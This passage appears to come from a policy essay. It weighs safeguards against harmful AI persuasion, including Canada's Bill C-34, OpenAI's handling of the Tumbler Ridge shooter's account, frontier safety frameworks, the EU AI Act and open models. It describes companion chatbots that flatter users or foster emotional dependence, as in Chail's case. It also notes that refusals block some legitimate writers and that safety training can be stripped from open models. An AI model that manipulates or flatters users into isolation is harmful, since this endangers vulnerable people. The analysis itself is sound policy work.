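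Bill C-34 would also limit companion features. Companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence or uses manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. Chail's last three weeks fit that description fairly well. But Rathje and colleagues traced more extreme views to one-sided facts rather than flattery, so a companion that didn't flatter its users could still have that effect. Some lonely people value these apps, and regulators would have to distinguish warmth from manipulation. The bill leaves that distinction largely to regulations and case-by-case judgment.

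### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

Companies also rely on people to review suspicious accounts and on police to act on the reviewers' findings. The best-known failure came before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account about eight months earlier.

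O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to a human reviewer. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, who could have visited the user, because it found no credible and imminent planning. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which the ban had not covered.

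O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since adopted more flexible criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local helplines.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article that proposes a legal framework for reporting, notes that Canadian and U.S. law allows companies to give officials personal information in an emergency but doesn't require it. On September 21, 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, claiming that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026).

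That claim is hard to judge from outside because it depends on what the attacker wrote and on what the police could have done eight months in advance about someone who may not have named a target. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the province wins, companies may start reporting far more users to avoid being sued, even though no legislature has told them to.

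Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to give the regulator their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications and the agencies they contacted, but it would not impose a duty to report. A company with no criteria could say so. Most of this information would be public, but companies would leave out the circumstances of each notification. B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

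Opponents of a duty to report object first on privacy grounds. Geist (2026) argues that making companies legally responsible for reporting private conversations would encourage them to watch their users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada questioned how far private companies should have to work for the state. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

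The second objection is that companies will report innocent people. When attackers are this rare, even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent people, and a company penalized for missing attackers but not for false reports will report too many. Reports of child abuse material show how large the volume can get. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to a US clearinghouse between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, compared with just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the following quarter. Unlike a reviewer judging an abusive image, one who reports a threat has to predict what a stranger will do.

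A mistaken report could also do harm. A police visit might confirm the fears of a man who already believes federal agents are after him. And once users know a chatbot may report them, those closest to violence may stop confiding in it. The company would then get no warning, and the chatbot would have no chance to talk them down.

The response should probably depend on how strong the evidence is. A novelist who is shown a helpline number by mistake loses only a few seconds, so a chatbot can offer one on weak evidence. Human review is more intrusive and needs stronger evidence. A call to the police should need much stronger evidence still, but not a specific date and target. This approach would not have satisfied everyone after Tumbler Ridge, but in June 2025 OpenAI could only ban the user or call the police, and it chose the ban, which helped nobody.

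Social media companies face a similar incentive over speech. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Bill C-34 would not force companies to remove hate speech, but critics fear that the threat of multi-million-dollar fines would lead companies to remove lawful posts as well. In Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, a digital rights group asks Parliament to require companies to protect users' rights in their safety plans. Lawmakers expected to consider amendments in the new year.

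### Which threat the rules assume

Company frameworks and EU rules all make assumptions about what AI persuasion could do, but few state those assumptions explicitly.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as banning the use of its models for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The framework was for severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls far below that threshold, and the harm of a stolen referendum is hard to measure in casualties or dollars. OpenAI therefore left both threats to usage rules, which it enforces after people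 have started using a model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This is broader than the majority model because it counts behavior as well as belief. But it assumes that someone misuses the model, and in Chail's case nobody misused Replika except Chail himself.

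The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the threat of fringe mobilization. It bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behavior in ways that cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban can apply even if only one person is harmed, and it covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. It would still be hard to apply to a chatbot that merely agrees with people, because a regulator would have to show that agreement was a manipulative technique.

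The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most powerful models, published in July 2025, reflects the majority model. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers who follow it must always assess, and the code describes this risk mainly as the distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could therefore follow the whole code without testing how its model talks to an isolated 19-year-old.

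Canada's bill, the newest of these measures, was written with a massacre in mind. It best fits the threat of mobilizing a fringe, at least in its chatbot rules, which concern what a single user says and how the chatbot replies.

### Models that no company controls

Nearly all of these chatbot safeguards stop working when someone downloads a model and runs it themselves. The developer can't see the conversations, and anyone with some skill can remove the safety training. Models altered in this way did worst in Tech Against Terrorism's July test, and the British trials showed that a model on a laptop can be persuasive too. Bill C-34 places its duties on the operator of a chatbot service, but when a propagandist runs a model on his own laptop, he is the operator.

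This matters most for people who set out to do harm, such as a government's propaganda unit or a man planning a bombing, because they have a reason to look for an unrestricted model. A lonely person looking for companionship mostly uses whatever app is popular, as Chail did, and never thinks about safeguards. Company safeguards are therefore most useful against unintended harm, which is also where the evidence that a chatbot affected someone's motive is strongest.

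Protection against deliberate misuse has to come later, from platforms that limit the reach of fake accounts and from police and guards. At Windsor, the last safeguard was an officer with a Taser, and that safeguard would have worked whatever software Chail had used. Stopping the release of open models would not recall the copies people already have, and it would hurt research, because several of the experiments on extremist chatbots and AI persuasion used models that anyone can download.

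The table sets out which threat each safeguard fits, and whether it still works when the person causing harm runs an open model.

| Safeguard | Threat it fits best | Evidence | Main cost or gap | Works against open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Fake crowds | AI persuaded people equally well when they took it for a person | Operators hide, and platforms may mislabel real users | Only if the platform spots the content |
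| Advertising transparency | Majority persuasion | Makes spending visible, with no proof that it changes votes | Misses unpaid posts, and Meta and Google left the EU market | Yes |
| Audits of chatbots | Majority persuasion | Hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week trial | Can miss a slant tailored to each user | No |
| Accuracy limits | False stories, in either model | Cut GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracies by nearly two-thirds | Leaves one-sided truths, and companies judge what is true | No |
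| Detecting coordination | Fake crowds | Caught older networks, untested on AI swarms | Can flag lawful protest | Yes |
| Refusal | Fringe, by lowering h | Uneven across models | Blocks some writers and researchers | No |
| De-escalation and support services | Fringe, by lowering p | Dialogue weakens beliefs, with no test on violence | The user can leave | No |
| Limits on companion features | Fringe, by lowering p | Indirect, from experiments on sycophancy | Some users lose comfort they value | No |
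| Human review and police referral | Fringe, by lowering p and h | One missed attacker, and a disputed claim that a call would have stopped her | Privacy and false accusation | No |
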